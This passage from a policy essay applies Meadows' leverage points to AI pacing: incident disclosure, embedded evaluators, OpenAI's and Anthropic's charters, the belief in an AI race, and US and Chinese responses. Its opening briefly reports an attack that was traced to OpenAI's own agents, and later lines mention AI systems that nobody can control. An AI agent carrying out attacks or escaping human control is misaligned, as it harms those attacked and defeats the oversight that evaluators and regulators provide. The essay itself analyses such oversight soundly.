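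This was not the result of a general duty to disclose. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. An incident that stays inside a company's own network has no victim to report it. Laws that require incident reports should matter most in those cases, but regulators also find it hardest to check compliance in them.

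Under a much older disclosure duty, companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to investors. Anthropic's filing of 26 October under that duty said it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to Tech Trenches. The public could therefore have learned of the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Such a filing is more credible than a blog post because a false statement in it carries legal risk. But it reported a decision that Anthropic had already made, and nothing in it suggests that the duty to report caused the decision.

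Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check the new one. Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, could help with this. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. They would verify that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. In October, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV.

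An evaluator who finds a vulnerability does more than one who publishes a score, because the finding gives the company something specific to repair. An evaluator could also confirm when a training run began. But evaluators in Amodei's September plan only verify, report and assess, so Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to start training.

The evidence for rank 6 is moderate for information that concerns a particular danger and reaches people who can act on it, and weak for general transparency. When factories had to publish their toxic emissions, the reported figures fell by more than the pollution did. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are too recent for a good difference-in-differences study of their effects.

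### Charters and goals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a public purpose into their legal structure. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Its non-profit parent, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's board and held about a quarter of its shares. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the directors over time.

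It is debatable whether OpenAI's restructuring moved its goal towards safety or away from it. The old structure capped investors' returns, and the new one gave them ordinary shares. This made it easier to raise money for larger training runs, which strengthens the loop at rank 7. A change meant to secure the company's public purpose, at rank 3, may therefore have sped up its growth.

OpenAI's history also shows that people with legal control of a company may be unable to exercise that control when staff and investors want something else. In November 2023, the non-profit's board, which had full legal control of OpenAI, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors did not present the dismissal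 as a dispute over safety, so it was not a direct test of OpenAI's goal.

Meadows infers a goal from behaviour, and the two companies behaved in ways that look similar in 2026. Both stopped some training, said they lost ground to competitors as a result, and kept selling new models. Their structures differ, so neither structure is an obvious explanation for the pauses. Before crediting either one, one would want evidence that the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust had insisted on the delay when others objected, or, for OpenAI, a case in which its Foundation overruled the company's managers.

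Neither company has given up trying to lead, and Amodei's theory depends on that aim. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which good practices help a company recruit staff and win customers until its rivals copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is a reinforcing loop that spreads caution, but he concedes that it works best for the leading company and that leading "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a race makes other companies race too. The net effect depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards faster than they copy its speed, and the only evidence Amodei offers is his own recruiting experience.

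OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. If the industry accepted this, its goal would change from building the most capable AI possible to building the most capable AI that people could control.

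The limit is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. A developer could also get round the limit by letting its model reason for longer, just as it could get round a compute threshold. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

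There is better evidence that changing a company's goals meets resistance than that it gives leverage. Anthropic's stock-market listing adds to the resistance, because the company now has public shareholders who expect growth. The prospectus may protect Anthropic a little, because it warned investors that safety work could slow the company, and they will find it harder to complain when that happens.

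### The belief in a race

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the belief behind much of this resistance. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the view that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because every month of extra speed is worth more to its security than any reduction in risk. He does not ask whether the race is real. He asks whether giving up oversight would help a country win, and says this depends on three assumptions:

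- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- **Regulation slows progress substantially.** He replies that well-designed rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- **Going faster makes a country safer.** He replies that unregulated AI would make disinformation and cyberattacks easier at first, then help more people to build biological weapons, and eventually lead to systems that nobody can control.

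The third reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, since winning the race with a system it can't control would not make any country secure.

His evidence on the first assumption is weaker, because test scores converge when the leader is close to full marks. If one model improves from 90 to 98 per cent and another from 81 to 96, the gap falls from 9 points to 2, although the second may still be far behind on harder problems. If the United States is only a few months ahead, it gains little by sacrificing safety for speed, but it can also pause only briefly without losing its lead. Lifland starts from the same short lead and concludes that slowing down has to involve China.

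The second assumption may matter most for pacing. Environmental rules mainly cost factories money, while a pause delays an AI developer, and people in a race care most about time. Evidence that pollution rules did little harm to industry gives some reason to expect the same of audits and incident reports, but it is much less relevant to a rule that makes companies wait 90 days.

American officials have publicly made the case for the race. According to Abiri, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. President Trump has described safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China.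 AI companies have made similar arguments. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

A more moderate version of the argument survives most of Abiri's criticism. If AI gives a large military advantage and a rival would not also slow down, a country that slows down alone loses part of its lead. Someone can believe this and still support safety rules that cause little delay. The Regulation Sacrifice, which gives reducing risk no weight against speed, is easier to criticize than the view many officials probably hold.

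Amodei holds a version of the moderate view. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on it. The most prominent call to slow down therefore came from someone who accepts that there is a race and wants to run it more carefully. In Meadows' terms, he is trying to change the speed of the system (rank 7) and some of its rules (rank 5) while leaving much of the paradigm (rank 2) in place.

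### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with them, according to UA.News. Slower progress could mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips. Other critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes rules to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and is mostly wary of the industry. Altman supported pacing and said that keeping people confident in American companies would justify the downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

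On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it counts as an informal agreement, the weakest kind of rule on Meadows' list. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Huang signed it while opposing a slowdown, which suggests the signatories did not regard it as a limit on speed.

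The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, with another exchange due by November. The American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The channel is an information flow, which is rank 6 on Meadows' list. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack and might build enough trust for a later agreement. It doesn't require either side to stop racing, just as Washington and Moscow went on building missiles for decades after they set up a hotline in 1963.

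These events fit Meadows' prediction that a system resists changes to its paradigm. They provide little evidence of how much leverage the paradigm has, because the belief in a race has not changed enough for anyone to observe the result. A government that stopped believing in the race would probably also have other reasons to regulate, such as a serious accident, so the effect of the change in belief would be hard to isolate.

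Resistance did not rise steadily with rank, however. Outside evaluators, at rank 6, met less resistance than slowing progress, at rank 7. Anthropic volunteered to accept evaluators, Altman promised to do the same, and six companies signed an accord with similar provisions within three weeks. Limits on speed would have hurt those companies more, and they drew open opposition. Resistance seems to have depended more on how much a measure would hurt the people affected than on its rank.

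Companies may also have accepted evaluators easily because evaluators can watch a training run but not stop it. Giving them the power to halt a run would turn an information flow into a balancing loop, which Meadows ranks two places lower in leverage. Companies should accept that more easily if, as she predicts, resistance increases with leverage, but they will fight it much harder if resistance depends on cost.
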